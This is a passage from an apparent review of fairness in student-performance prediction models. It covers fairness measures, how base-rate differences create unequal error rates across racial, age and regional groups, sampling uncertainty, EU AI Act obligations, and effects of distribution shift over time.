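Comparing average predictions among students with the same outcome suits essay marks and test scores, where people ask whether equally good students get equal scores. In the college example, the average predicted risk was 8 points higher for evening students who failed than for day students who failed. Among those who passed, the gap was 9 points. Yet the model gave the same prediction to day and evening students with the same risk. The gaps arise because the model can't predict exactly who will fail, and more evening students are at high risk.

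### Why the measures conflict

Take a group of N students with base rate p. Of the pN students who fail, the model flags a share TPR, the true positive rate. Let PPV (positive predictive value, another name for precision) be the share of flags that are right. Each right flag then comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones on average. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N students who pass gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

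If a model has the same precision and true positive rate for two groups with different base rates (the shares of students who fail), its false positive rates for them will generally differ. With a precision of 60% and a true positive rate of 70%, the false positive rate is about 5% in a group with a 10% base rate and 20% in a group with a 30% base rate. To lower the second group's false positive rate to 5% while still finding 70% of its failing students, the model's precision for that group would have to rise to 85%. A flagged student would then have an 85% chance of failing in the second group but a 60% chance in the first. All three measures can match across the groups only if the base rates are equal, the model's flags are always right, or it flags nobody who fails.

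The two fairness measures disagreed sharply in the law-school results. Of Le Quy and colleagues' six models, the one with the largest equalized-odds gap (0.81 on a scale from 0 to 2) had the smallest ABROCA, 0.03. AdaFair had no equalized-odds gap but a larger ABROCA, 0.08. Audits of Wisconsin's early warning system also disagreed in this way.

A gap in false positive rates therefore doesn't prove that a model treats equally risky students differently. It still burdens the second group, where one in five passing students is flagged needlessly. By the formula, if that group's false positive rate were 30% instead of 20%, with the same share of failing students found, only half of its flags would be correct. The flags would then be less reliable for that group, and the difference in base rates wouldn't account for this.

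### Sorting students by their results makes any model look biased

Even a calibrated model will, on average, overestimate students who end up with low marks and underestimate those who end up with high marks, because its predictions shrink toward the mean. With a mean of 70 and an R² of 0.5, predictions for students who score 50 should average 10 points too high. An audit that sorts students by final mark will find this gap, but the gap results from the model's R² and is not in itself evidence of bias.

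A better check groups students by something the school knew when it made the prediction, such as last year's marks. A good model's errors should average about zero in each group. If the model overestimates students with the lowest earlier marks, its predictions don't account for those marks properly, and the school can correct that. The auditor should also group students by predicted score to check calibration.

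The auditor should still report the model's average error at each final mark, alongside the error expected from shrinkage toward the average. If predictions for students who score 50 are 14 points too high, and shrinkage accounts for only 10, the other 4 points need an explanation. The auditor should also report what share of the students who failed would have been flagged by the model. Schools can use this share to see how many struggling students the model would miss, though it isn't a test for bias.

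Comparing groups of students with the same actual score has the same problem. If a model's predictions are right on average within each group, they shrink toward that group's mean. For example, if two groups have means of 75 and 65 and the model has an R² of 0.5 within each, the average predictions for students with the same actual score will differ by 5 points between the groups. Only a gap clearly larger or smaller than this suggests a further problem.

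If two people have marked each essay independently, an auditor can sort the essays into bands by the first person's mark, then compare the model's average mark with the second person's in each band. Inconsistency in the first person's marks affects both averages equally, so any gap between them reflects a difference between the model and human markers.

### Gaps that arise by chance

A group's error rate depends on fewer students than the size of the group suggests. If a group has 200 students and 10% of them fail, its false negative rate is calculated from only those 20. If the true rate is 40%, the 95% margin of error is about 21 points either way.

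Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026), in *Beyond "Biased or Not"*, simulated models that made errors equally often in every group. When a group had only ten of the dataset's 1,000 students, the measured gap in false positive rates ranged from −11.5 to +18.8 points in the middle 90% of simulations. Only seven of the ten students counted toward the rate, so one mistake moved it by 14 points. The measured gap in AUC varied even more when just one of the ten students had the outcome, ranging from −0.56 to +0.40 although the true AUC was 0.6 in both groups.

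Chance affects ABROCA differently because the measure adds up absolute differences, which can't cancel out. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated two equally large groups with the same true ROC curve and an AUC of 0.8. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 test students, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. The college's value of 0.10 would therefore be unremarkable in a test on 100 students. Chance values were higher when one group was much smaller than the other or when one outcome was rare, and both are common in dropout data.

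A remedy is to compare the observed ABROCA with the values that chance produces in the same data. In *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers (2025) proposes shuffling the students' group labels many times and recalculating ABROCA each time. If 3% of the shuffled values exceed the observed one, the p-value is 0.03. When the groups fail at different rates, it seems safer to shuffle the labels separately among students who failed and those who passed, so that each group keeps the same number of failures.

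This test limits false alarms but often misses real gaps. Borchers found that with 1,000 test students, half in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the true AUCs differed by at least 0.1. Detecting a gap of 0.05 often required well over 2,000 students. When one group made up 90% of the students, even 2,000 were too few to detect a gap of 0.1 reliably. Test sets in studies of higher education rarely exceed 2,000 students, so many findings of "no bias" are very weak evidence of fairness.

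Confidence intervals make this uncertainty visible. For the difference between two rates r_a and r_b, based on n_a and n_b students, an approximate 95% interval is

(r_a − r_b) ± 1.96 × √[r_a(1 − r_a)/n_a + r_b(1 − r_b)/n_b].

Choi and colleagues give an example from the records of 3,630 college students. Among students who dropped out, their model wrongly expected 67.9% of the women and 61.6% of the men to graduate. The test set had roughly 210 dropouts of each sex, so the formula gives an interval of about −3 to 15 percentage points for the 6-point gap. The researchers got almost the same interval from Newcombe's method, which works better for small groups. The data are consistent with no gap, but also with a 15-point gap, which a college should worry about.

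There is no equally simple formula for AUC, so Choi and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the same students, allowing repeats, and recalculating the gap each time. They found an AUC gap of 0.032, with an interval from −0.004 to 0.069. This interval is probably too narrow, because each sample had 3,630 students, the size of the whole dataset, even though 70% of that data was used for training. An interval based only on the test students would be almost twice as wide.

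Choi and colleagues also recommend bootstrapping when a school can't collect data on more students from a small group. Bootstrapping repeatedly resamples the students already in the data, so it shows how uncertain the estimate is but can't add the variety that a tiny sample lacks. Pooling data from several schools or years would help more, if the model and the students are similar enough across them.

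Tutoring data can provide less evidence than its size suggests, because one student's answers tend to resemble one another. The MATHia students in Zambrano and colleagues' study solved an average of 1,425 problem steps each, so even 14 students produce thousands of answers. A bootstrap should therefore draw whole students instead of single answers. An auditor should also account for the number of comparisons, because testing 20 groups at the usual 5% level produces about one false alarm on average, even if the model is fair to all of them.

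Choi and colleagues conclude that researchers should estimate how biased a model is, using at least two measures, instead of asking whether it is biased. This is good advice for research, but a school still has to decide whether to use the model. It can set in advance the largest gap between groups that it would accept. The model passes if the whole interval estimated for the gap lies within that limit. Otherwise, the school needs more data or a use in which errors do less harm.

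### Test on the students the school will score

Most studies set aside a random part of an old dataset for testing, which shows how the model would have done for similar students in the same years. A school should instead test the model on its own most recent students whose results are known, and train it only on earlier ones. If staff already acted on the model's predictions, the auditor should also record who received help, because a student correctly flagged as likely to fail may pass as a result of that help, making the prediction look wrong.

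The test must also include the students whom researchers often drop, because a working system would have to score them. Verger and colleagues removed students who had withdrawn from their courses, 24% of the records, which left only students who had passed or failed. But students who withdraw are among those an early warning system most needs to find. The study also removed students for whom a measure of local poverty was missing. Choi and colleagues similarly left out almost 800 of 4,424 students so that everyone in the data had either graduated or dropped out.

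### What does a school owe students at different risk?

People who agree on all the numbers can still disagree about which gap is unfair. In *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction*, Dunkelau and Duong (2022) argue for equal error rates across groups, a standard called equalized odds. They point out that everyone who applies for a loan wants approval, but a student benefits from being flagged only if they need help. The best prediction for every student is therefore the correct one, and no group should get correct predictions less often. Kizilcec and Lee also consider equalized odds the most suitable standard for predicting dropout.

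Dunkelau and Duong add that a model may reflect differences in students' recorded results, because these correspond to real differences in achievement. They apply this even to a college that marks minority students unfairly, since unfair marks would still lower those students' final grades. Their argument fails in this case because, by their own definition, the records would no longer reflect what the students had achieved. The model would predict the unfair grades accurately, so comparing its predictions with them could not reveal the problem. The college would have to check the marking itself, for example by having other people mark a sample of the work with the names removed.

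Others hold that students at equal risk should get equal treatment, whatever their group. The college in the example follows this rule by using the same 40% risk threshold for everyone. It could lower the evening students' false positive rate to the day students' 14% by withdrawing about two-thirds of the evening flags at random, but about 130 students who go on to fail would lose their help. Dunkelau and Duong acknowledge that equalized odds usually requires different thresholds for different groups, which means using race or sex in the decision and may be illegal. The equal-risk rule avoids this, but it works badly if the model has much less information about one group, as when the college loses its evening students' records.

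Counterfactual fairness, a stricter version of equal treatment, requires that a student's prediction stay the same if the student belonged to another group. Kim and Kim test this idea by training models only on inputs that the student's sex or disability doesn't influence. Finding those inputs requires knowing which variables affect which others, and for most of their datasets they estimated this with an algorithm. If the estimate is wrong, the predictions may still be influenced by a student's sex or disability.

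People who put need first would give more help to groups that have had less. One way is to require a model to flag the same share of students in every group, but Gardner and colleagues object that this can hide a real need. Women are more likely than men to drop out of some online data science courses, and a model under this rule couldn't flag a larger share of them. A better way is to estimate how much help would improve each student's chances. Suppose tutoring would lower one student's risk of failing from 90% to 85% and another's from 40% to 15%. The second student would gain far more, but a ranking by risk would put the first student ahead. Few schools have good enough evidence about their own programs to estimate such gains.

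Calibrated risks, one threshold for everyone, and a check that the model doesn't miss failing students in one group much more often than in others seem the best starting point when offering help to the wrong student does little harm. If a school also wants to favor disadvantaged students, it can openly reserve places for them instead of adjusting the predictions. For probation or exclusion, a large gap in false positive rates between groups is a good reason not to use the score.

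### What the law requires

Gardner and colleagues cite Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, under which even a neutral-looking practice can be illegal if it has an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group. But Title VII covers employment, and racial discrimination in federally funded schools falls under Title VI.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems as high-risk if they decide admission, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should receive, or watch for cheating in tests. An essay scorer clearly evaluates learning outcomes, and tutoring software that estimates mastery to choose the next lesson probably does too. A dropout score that only prompts a call from a counselor is harder to classify. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) stresses that the high-risk rules cover specified uses, not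 everything in a field such as education.

These rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to the late preparation of technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. Some systems already on the market may have longer, under a grace period that Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes.

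Once the rules apply, providers of high-risk systems must have procedures to detect, prevent and correct biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The amendment does not specify a fairness measure or an acceptable gap, so providers will have to justify their own choice of measure. This is much easier if they choose it before seeing the results.

The amendment also removes an obstacle to audits. European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin and health, which auditors need to compare a model's errors across groups defined by those traits. The AI Act originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. The exception now also covers schools and others that use such systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems, but only where the data are strictly necessary and under strict safeguards.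 Marks, sex and family income don't count as sensitive data under this law, so a school can compare errors by earlier achievement under ordinary data protection rules.

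## Do the errors fall on particular racial, social or regional groups?

In most US studies, models wrongly predict failure for successful Black and Hispanic students more often than for successful White and Asian students, and they more often miss White and Asian students who fail. Much of this difference comes from differences in the groups' average results, so it can happen even when the training data represent every group well. Studies tend to find little difference if they compare groups with similar results or measure only how well a model ranks students.

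### How a gap in results becomes a gap in errors

Suppose students in group A average 75 points and those in group B average 65. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the model accounts for half of the variance within each group. Students succeed if they score at least 70, and the school flags everyone whose predicted score is below 70.

If the model's inputs reveal a student's group, directly or indirectly, shrinkage gives students who score 75 an average prediction of 75 in group A but 70 in group B. All of these students succeed, but the school flags 16% of them in group A and 50% in group B. Among students who score 65, the school fails to flag 50% in group A and 16% in group B.

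| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students who succeed | 69% | 31% |
| Students predicted to succeed | 76% | 24% |
| Successful students wrongly flagged | 10% | 46% |
| Failing students missed | 46% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 79% | 79% |

Accuracy and AUC are the same in both groups because group B is a mirror image of group A. The predicted scores are also right on average in each group. An audit that checked only these measures would miss that the school flags nearly half of group B's successful students.

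The cutoff also exaggerates the difference between the groups. Their success rates differ by 38 percentage points, but their predicted success rates differ by 52. This is because predictions vary less than results within each group, while the group averages stay 10 points apart.

Most of the students wrongly flagged are those who succeed by a modest margin. A student in group B who scores 90 has only a 7% chance of being flagged. Brookings' *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* attributes biased predictions to gaps in results between racial groups, combined with differences in how widely results vary within each group. In this example, results vary equally in both groups, so the gap in averages is enough to bias the predictions.

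### Who finishes a college degree

Gándara and colleagues found this pattern in data from the Education Longitudinal Study of 2002, which followed a national sample of US tenth-graders. They predicted which of the students who went to a four-year college would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of their expected high school graduation. The 27 inputs included grades, college preparation, family background and high school characteristics. They trained four kinds of model (decision tree, random forest, logistic regression and support vector machine) on 80% of the students and tested them on the rest, repeating this with 30 random splits. The models were right about 77% of the time on average.

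The table shows the random forest's errors.

| Group | Earned a degree | Graduates predicted to fail | Non-graduates predicted to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 73% | 6% | 73% |
| White | 72% | 12% | 65% |
| Hispanic | 63% | 21% | 28% |
| Black | 56% | 19% | 33% |

The figures in the table imply that the random forest was right about 73% of White students, 75% of Black students, and 76% of Hispanic and Asian students. Gándara and colleagues conclude that the models are less accurate for Black and Hispanic students, which is misleading if accuracy means the share of correct predictions. The groups differ in the direction of the errors. As in the example, the model also exaggerated the gap between groups. It predicted success for 84% of White students and 60% of Black students, but 72% and 56% earned a degree.

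If a college used these predictions for admissions, it would turn away Black and Hispanic applicants who would have graduated. If it used them to offer support, more of these students would get help they didn't need, while about two-thirds of the White and Asian students who would not graduate would get none. Gándara and colleagues acknowledge that a biased model could direct more resources to disadvantaged students, but warn staff against assuming those students will probably fail.

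They also tested four ways of reducing the gaps:

- Reweighting gave more weight in training to successful students from disadvantaged groups. It barely helped, so the researchers doubt that a shortage of such students in the data was a main cause.
- A method called the disparate impact remover altered other inputs, such as native language and family composition, to make them less informative about race. This narrowed the gaps, especially for Black students, but did not close them.
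- Exponentiated gradient reduction added a fairness requirement to the training itself. It reduced the gaps most consistently, but also left some of them.
- A meta-classifier, which also builds fairness into training, narrowed the gaps in error rates but not the gap in predicted success.

The first three methods lowered accuracy by at most one or two points. The meta-classifier reportedly raised it by 10 to 17 points, which is hard to believe, because a fairness requirement restricts a model and gives it no new information about students. Other researchers should replicate that result before a college relies on it.

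### Equal accuracy in ninth-grade mathematics

In *Who Gets the Benefit of the Doubt?*, Jeong, Wu and colleagues (2022) give the clearest example of a model that is equally accurate across groups but makes unequal errors. They predicted whether students would be in the top or bottom half in ninth-grade mathematics. One dataset covered about 3,000 students at ten private middle schools, and the other over 20,000 students at 940 public and private high schools across the US. Both included earlier results and surveys of students and parents. In the high school data, accuracy was 68% using earlier results alone and 75% with the other information added.

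The researchers compared White and Asian students with Black, Hispanic and Native American students. In the high school data, a random forest was right 75.0% of the time for both groups. But it placed 37% of the top-half Black, Hispanic and Native American students in the bottom half, compared with 21% of the top-half White and Asian students. It also placed 30% of the bottom-half White and Asian students in the top half, compared with 18% of the bottom-half Black, Hispanic and Native American students. The middle school data showed the same pattern with smaller gaps, and the difference between the two groups' actual results was also smaller.

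A school that used the model to assign students to advanced mathematics would therefore exclude many capable Black, Hispanic and Native American students. Jeong and colleagues point out that missing an early algebra class can keep a student out of later courses, so one wrong prediction can affect a student for years.

To find the cause, the researchers removed low-scoring Black, Hispanic and Native American students from the high school data until this group had the same share of students in the top half as the comparison group. The model still underestimated 27% of the group's top-half students, against 15% in the comparison group. The gap in average results may still explain much of this difference. Removing low-scoring students doesn't change the scores of those who remain, and more of the top-half students in the lower-scoring group may have been just above the cutoff.

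The researchers found that the five inputs that best revealed a student's race were the student's first language, one parent's marital status, family income, and the other parent's education and occupation. Removing these five reduced the gap in underestimated students from 16 points to 11 and hardly changed accuracy. Removing all the information about parents and social background reduced the gap to 9 points but lowered accuracy to about 71%.

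### What happens when the racial mix of the training data changes?

To test the effect of skewed training data, Jeong and colleagues then varied the share of Black, Hispanic and Native American students in the data from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, keeping the total number of students the same.

Adding Black, Hispanic and Native American students to the training data did not bring the two groups' error rates together, which it should have done if underrepresentation caused the unequal errors. As their share of the high school data rose from 0% to 100%, the model underestimated more top-half students in both groups (from about 20% to 50%) and overestimated fewer bottom-half students (from about 40% to 10%). Accuracy within each group changed by no more than 5 points, rising for these students and falling for White and Asian students. The gaps in error rates remained at every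 mix and were smallest when the training data contained only White and Asian students.

The reason is that 57% of the White and Asian students were in the top half, compared with 38% of the others. A model trained on more students from the lower-scoring group has fewer successful students in its training data, so it predicts success for any student only when the evidence is stronger. The eleven models' ROC curves almost coincided, so they ranked students about equally well and differed mainly in their threshold for predicting success. A school could get almost the same effect by training one model on all students and changing its threshold.

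The racial mix probably mattered because students with similar records had different results in the two groups. If the inputs had included everything relevant, a flexible model could have learned the same rule from either group. Better information about students may therefore help more than a different racial balance.

Jeong and colleagues describe the all-White-and-Asian training set as potentially the fairest because it gives the fewest underestimates. That makes sense for advanced classes, where overestimating a student gives them a chance. In an early warning system, overestimating a struggling student leaves them without help, and this training set produces the most overestimates. The experiment also provides little evidence about groups with only a few dozen records, since both groups here were large enough to train a model on their own.

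### Too pessimistic and too optimistic at once

Bird, Castleman and Song (2023), in *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about Black students in Virginia's community colleges. They used two logistic regression models, neither of which included race as an input. One used 5.2 million course records to predict whether students would earn at least a C in a course. The other predicted whether about 386,000 students would complete a degree or certificate within six years.

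Both models' error rates suggested that they underestimated Black students, as in earlier research. But when Bird and colleagues compared students with the same predicted chance of passing a course, Black students passed less often than White students. This held at nearly every level of predicted risk, so the model overestimated Black students' chances.

Both findings can be true because earlier grades and other inputs reflect only part of the difference in results between the groups. Black students get lower predictions on average, so the model flags more of those who go on to pass. But the predictions for Black students are still too high on average, so a college that tutored the students with the lowest predictions would help some White students ahead of Black students at greater risk.

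Bird and colleagues estimate that if a college targeted students in the lowest tenth of course predictions, correcting this bias would include 23% more Black students. The true figure may be lower, because their simulation swaps White students for Black students until those selected from both groups have the same average success rate. Even with a perfectly calibrated model, these averages could differ if more of the selected Black students were at very high risk. The evidence of bias is weaker for the degree model, where the two groups' success rates were much closer at low predicted scores.

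They also cut the number of other students in the training data to match the number of Black students. This made almost no difference to the course model and increased the degree model's bias among the students at highest risk. The amount of data the college had on a student mattered more. The bias was more than twice as large for first-time students, who had no college grades yet, as for returning students. Black students were more likely to be in their first term, so high school transcripts or a survey at enrollment might help more than rebalancing.

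### When the majority gets the false alarms

Students in the largest group in the training data can be wrongly flagged more often than others. In McConvey and colleagues' Ontario data, students under 25 made up 69% of the 168,550 records. Before calibration, the model wrongly flagged 12% of successful students under 25, compared with about 5% of successful older students. It missed 34% of the under-25s who did not complete their program on time, 54% of those aged 25 to 35 and 62% of those over 35.

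These figures imply that about 70% of the under-25s succeeded, compared with 82% of the older students. As in the US studies of race, the group with the lower success rate got more false alarms, and the other group had more of its struggling students overlooked. Struggling older students can be easy to miss because most older students do well.

### Studies that found little or no difference

Švábenský, Verger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in Models for Predicting Academic Performance of Filipino Students*, expected to find bias by region. They studied 5,986 Ateneo de Manila University students who were learning from home during the COVID-19 lockdowns, some in places with slow internet. From 48.7 million records of activity on the university's online platform, they calculated 27 measures, such as how many resources a student opened and how long the student waited between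 visits. They used these measures to predict whether each assignment or quiz grade would be below average.

The best model, a random forest, had an AUC of 0.75 overall and 0.74 to 0.77 in each of five regional groups. The researchers conclude that it treated no group unfairly. The similar AUCs are good evidence that the model ranked students about equally well in the larger groups, but 84% of the students with a known location were in Metro Manila, and only 49 were abroad. The researchers also didn't compare how often the model wrongly flagged successful students in each region, so they can't rule out the kind of error that Jeong and colleagues found.

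The random forest's MADD, which compares the spread of predictions between groups, ranged from 0.14 for Metro Manila to 0.55 for students abroad. Švábenský and colleagues consider this fair because the values are much closer to 0 than to the maximum of 2. That standard is lenient, since the day and evening students in the earlier example had a MADD of only 0.6 despite very different false positive rates. But the high value for students abroad could easily be due to chance, because there were so few of them.

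The most likely reason for the null result is that grades were distributed similarly in all the regions, so little in the data would lead a model to predict lower grades for one region than another. All the students had also been admitted to the same university, so the finding may not apply to a school system in which poor regions have much lower results.

In the MATHia study by Zambrano and colleagues, AUC also differed little between racial groups, ranging from 0.769 for Asian students to 0.786 for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander students. The researchers suggest that the large dataset and the students' shared school district helped keep the differences small. MATHia's developers had also spent years adjusting exercises so that the model would fit them better.

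Zambrano and colleagues also tested a second model, which detects careless mistakes. They left one group at a time out of the training data and then tested the model on that group. Its correlation with the target was 0.840 for all students and at most 0.02 lower for any group, even one left out of training. This suggests that a model can work for students it was not trained on if they behave much like the others. However, the target came from the knowledge-tracing model, so we can't tell from this test whether that model judged the students correctly.

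### Students with disabilities and language learners

The MATHia data included 838 students with special needs and 1,296 English learners. The AUC was slightly higher for both groups than for other students, at 0.788 against 0.781 for special needs and 0.790 against 0.780 for English learners. But AUC measures only how well a model ranks outcomes, so similar values don't rule out the overestimates that Stinar and colleagues found for weak readers using the same tutor.

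The evidence on disability from online courses is less reassuring. Opoku, Pei and Xing (2025), in *Unveiling Accuracy-Fairness Trade-Offs*, studied 25,690 Open University students in Britain, about 10% of whom had a disability. They compared groups by disability, local deprivation, age and sex, and report that standard models were often biased but that mitigation reduced the disparities. They counted students who withdrew as having failed, which keeps those students in the analysis, but a student who withdrew because of illness may need different help from one who couldn't follow the course.

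A student's first language can affect predictions even when nobody groups students by it. In the US mathematics data, first language was the strongest clue to race, so including it in a model could make predictions more pessimistic for some groups. First language can affect essay scores more directly, as the TOEFL results showed.

### Why do the studies disagree?

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers use different measures. The US studies of race compared error rates at a threshold between groups whose success rates differed by up to 19 points. The Philippine and MATHia studies relied mainly on AUC, which would have shown no gap between groups A and B in the example. In Virginia, AUC was only 1.5% to 3% lower for Black students, but the error rates and calibration pointed to larger differences. One study can therefore report bias and another report none even when their models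 behave in much the same way.

Bias also depends on which data a model uses. Gándara and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Yu and colleagues that compared several sources of college data. Models using every source except click data wrongly predicted failure more often for at least one group among Black, Hispanic and international students. This fits the Philippine result, which also came from online activity alone. Cheng, Pei and Liu (2025), in *Balancing Act*, found that adding students' practice activity to demographic data reduced bias in predicting who would fail an Advanced Placement statistics exam. Balancing the data did not always help. The study had only 215 students, about 25 of them neither White nor Asian, so a few unusual students could have changed the results.

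Chance also affects the measured gaps, especially for small groups. In the national data from 2002, the gaps for Black and Hispanic students varied more from one random split to another than those for White students. A college that tests its model on a single split could therefore get a different result from one that repeats the test 30 times.

Bird and colleagues write that researchers have found bias in nearly all studies of student success. The groups' different success rates make some gap almost inevitable, which is enough to explain most of the US results. Publication bias may add to the number of positive findings, because papers that find a gap are more interesting than papers that don't. Findings would be easier to compare if researchers reported each group's success rate, calibration and both error rates, whether or not they found a gap.

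## What happens when the students differ from those in the training data?

A distribution shift is any difference between the students a model was trained on and the students whose performance it predicts. Some shift is normal, because a model always learns from earlier students and sometimes from students elsewhere. The model can still rank new students well as long as students with the same record get roughly the same results as before. If that relation changes, for instance because an exam gets harder or a course moves online, the model can become less accurate, and less fair to some groups, even though nobody has altered it.

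### Three kinds of shift

Let X be a student's record and Y the result. P(X) describes how common each kind of record is, and P(Y | X) gives the chance of each result for students with a given record.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | School example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y \| X) | A college admits more students with weak math grades, but students with any given grade fail as often as before |
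| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X \| Y) | A recession makes more students drop out for paid work, and their records look like those of earlier dropouts |
| Concept shift | P(Y \| X) | Often P(X) | A department makes its exam harder, so students whose grades used to be good enough now fail |

These kinds of shift overlap. A label shift also changes P(Y | X), because if more students fail but the records of failing students look the same as before, a student with any given record is now more likely to fail. Some researchers use the term "concept shift" only when P(X) stays the same, but moving a course online usually changes both what students do and how that behavior relates to their results.

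### When more students fail than before

Suppose a model correctly identifies 80% of failing students and wrongly flags 10% of passing students. Label shift leaves both rates unchanged, because the students in each group still resemble earlier students in that group. The table shows the results for a class of 1,000.

| | 10% fail | 30% fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failing students flagged | 80 of 100 | 240 of 300 |
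| Passing students flagged | 90 of 900 | 70 of 700 |
| Flags that are right | 80/170 = 47% | 240/310 = 77% |
| Unflagged students who fail | 20/830 = 2% | 60/690 = 9% |

The flags become much more reliable, but the school now has 310 students to help instead of 170, and it misses three times as many who fail. If the failure rate instead fell from 30% to 10%, advisors used to three in four flags being correct would find that more than half were wrong.

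The risk estimates also need correcting. Under label shift, every student's odds of failing change by the same factor, the new overall odds divided by the old ones. Here the factor is (0.3/0.7)/(0.1/0.9), or about 3.9, so a student whose risk the model estimates at 20% now has a risk of about 49%. The ranking of students doesn't change, so the problem would not show up in the AUC.

### Which fairness guarantees survive?

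In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) study what happens when failure rates change by different amounts in different groups. They assume label shift within each group, which means that the failure rate can change but the distribution of features among students who fail, and among those who pass, stays the same. They prove that a model that satisfied equalized odds before the shift still does afterward, because each group's true positive and false positive rates don't change. Each group's ROC curve and AUC also stay the same.

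Two other guarantees can fail. Demographic parity requires a school to flag the same share of students in every group, and predictive parity requires flags to be right equally often in every group. The share of a group that the school flags is

π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR,

where π is the group's failure rate. Suppose that 10% of students fail in both of two groups, and the model has the rates from the table. The school flags 17% of each group, and 47% of the flags are right in each. If the failure rate then rises to 30% in one group only, the school flags 31% of that group, and 77% of those flags are right. Equalized odds still holds, but the other two guarantees have failed without any change to the model.

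Asiaee and Aryan also prove that no model of any use can satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a shift, unless the changes in the groups' failure rates are in one particular ratio. If the model has the same error rates in both groups, both failure rates must change by the same number of percentage points. A college that promises to flag equal shares of each group would therefore have to reset its thresholds whenever the groups' results change.

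The reassuring result about equalized odds assumes that failing students' records stay similar when the failure rate changes, which is often untrue in schools. Failing usually means scoring below a cutoff, so when more students fail, the additional ones are mostly students who would previously have just passed. Their records are better than those of earlier failing students, so a model will miss them more often.

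Suppose that records and results both follow bell curves, records account for half of the variance in results, and a school flags the 15% of students with the weakest records. If 10% of students fail, the school correctly flags about 60% of them and wrongly flags 10% of those who pass. If the pass mark then rises so that 30% fail, the school correctly flags only about 38% of failing students and wrongly flags 5% of those who pass. If the pass mark rises only in a department where one group is concentrated, the two groups' error rates will no longer be equal. Asiaee and Aryan's theorem is correct, but a school should check why its failure rate changed before relying on it.

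### Why older records can make a model worse

More years of data reduce chance errors, but they also include students whose results followed an older pattern. Suppose a college enrolls 100 students a year with a certain kind of record. Their dropout rate has risen by 2 percentage points a year and will be 30% this year. The college estimates this year's rate by averaging the rates of past years.

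| Years of data | Average estimate | Typical chance error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 4.5 points | 4.9 points |
| 2 | 27% | 3.1 points | 4.3 points |
| 10 | 19% | 1.2 points | 11.1 points |

Two years of data are slightly better than one, but ten are much worse than either. If the college had 10,000 such students a year, chance would hardly matter, and last year's data alone would be best. A large college can therefore discard old records sooner than a small one.

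Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When the Past Misleads*, tested this first in a simulation. They created 50 periods of 5,000 people each and used logistic regression to predict results in the last period from a growing number of earlier ones. When nothing changed over time, adding periods improved the AUC slightly at first and then made no difference. Covariate shift alone did no harm. Under concept shift, the AUC was stable at first, then fell steadily as they added older data. When both shifts happened together, the AUC fell less.

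The result for covariate shift is probably too reassuring. Yao and colleagues generated the outcomes with a logistic formula and fitted a logistic model to them, so one formula was right for every kind of person. A school's model is usually an approximation, fitted mainly to the kinds of students most common in its training data. If a college starts to admit many older students, the approximation may be poor for them even if their chances of success have not changed.

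Yao and colleagues then used records from 23 community colleges that serve many minority students in a southern US state. The data covered 1,307,789 students who first enrolled between 2010 and 2021. The models predicted whether a student would return to the same college the following fall. For each college, the researchers tested on students who entered in 2021. They trained first on students who entered in 2020, then added one earlier year at a time, back to 2010.

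Older training data made little difference at some colleges and brought a steady but modest improvement at others. At a third set of colleges, the AUC rose at first and then fell as the training data went further back.

Yao and colleagues call concept shift a key contributor to the declines, but their evidence is mixed. Across all the data, none of their measures of shift had a significant effect on AUC. When they divided the training sets into thirds by size, concept shift had a significant negative effect in the largest third. This fits the arithmetic above, since chance errors can hide the effect in small datasets. But they split the data by size only after they had found no significant effect in the main analysis, so the result needs to be confirmed on other data.

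They estimated that the interaction between covariate and concept shift had a positive effect on AUC, which is consistent with the simulation, where the combined shift did less harm. This is evidence against their conclusion that the two shifts make each other's effects worse.

The students who entered in 2021 are also an unusual test because they started college during the pandemic. Records from 2012 may have been less relevant to them than to students who entered in 2019. Because Yao and colleagues measured only AUC, they could not detect whether old data had made the predictions too optimistic for everyone.

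### When one group changes and another doesn't

Old data can make predictions more accurate for one group and less accurate for another. Suppose that a second group of 100 students a year has a constant dropout rate of 30%. Using ten years of data instead of one reduces the typical error for that group from 4.6 percentage points to 1.4, but raises it for the first group from 4.9 to 11.1. A college that looked only at the average over all its students could miss how badly the model misjudges the first group.

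Yao and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation where one group's results changed and the other's did not. Adding older data lowered the AUC for the changing group and raised it for the stable one, because it shifted the shared model toward the stable group's pattern. When they divided people by two traits, the gap between the four groups grew if the shifts went in opposite directions and could shrink if they went in the same direction.

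The four groups in the college data were defined by sex and by whether students were Black, Hispanic or Native American. The gap between the highest and lowest AUC was larger when the groups' concept shifts were more unequal. Unequal covariate shifts had no such effect. No group was consistently the worst off, so a college can't assume that the group worst off at another college will also be worst off at its own. The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks, because training sets that start in 2010 and 2011 contain nearly the same students.

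Two studies from a research group in Australia reached different conclusions about whether unfairness increases with drift, or shift over time. In *When the Past != The Future*, Deho, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured drift in the features and outcomes of student data and report that unfairness rose in direct proportion to it. Drift in the features, called covariate drift, had more effect than drift in the outcomes.

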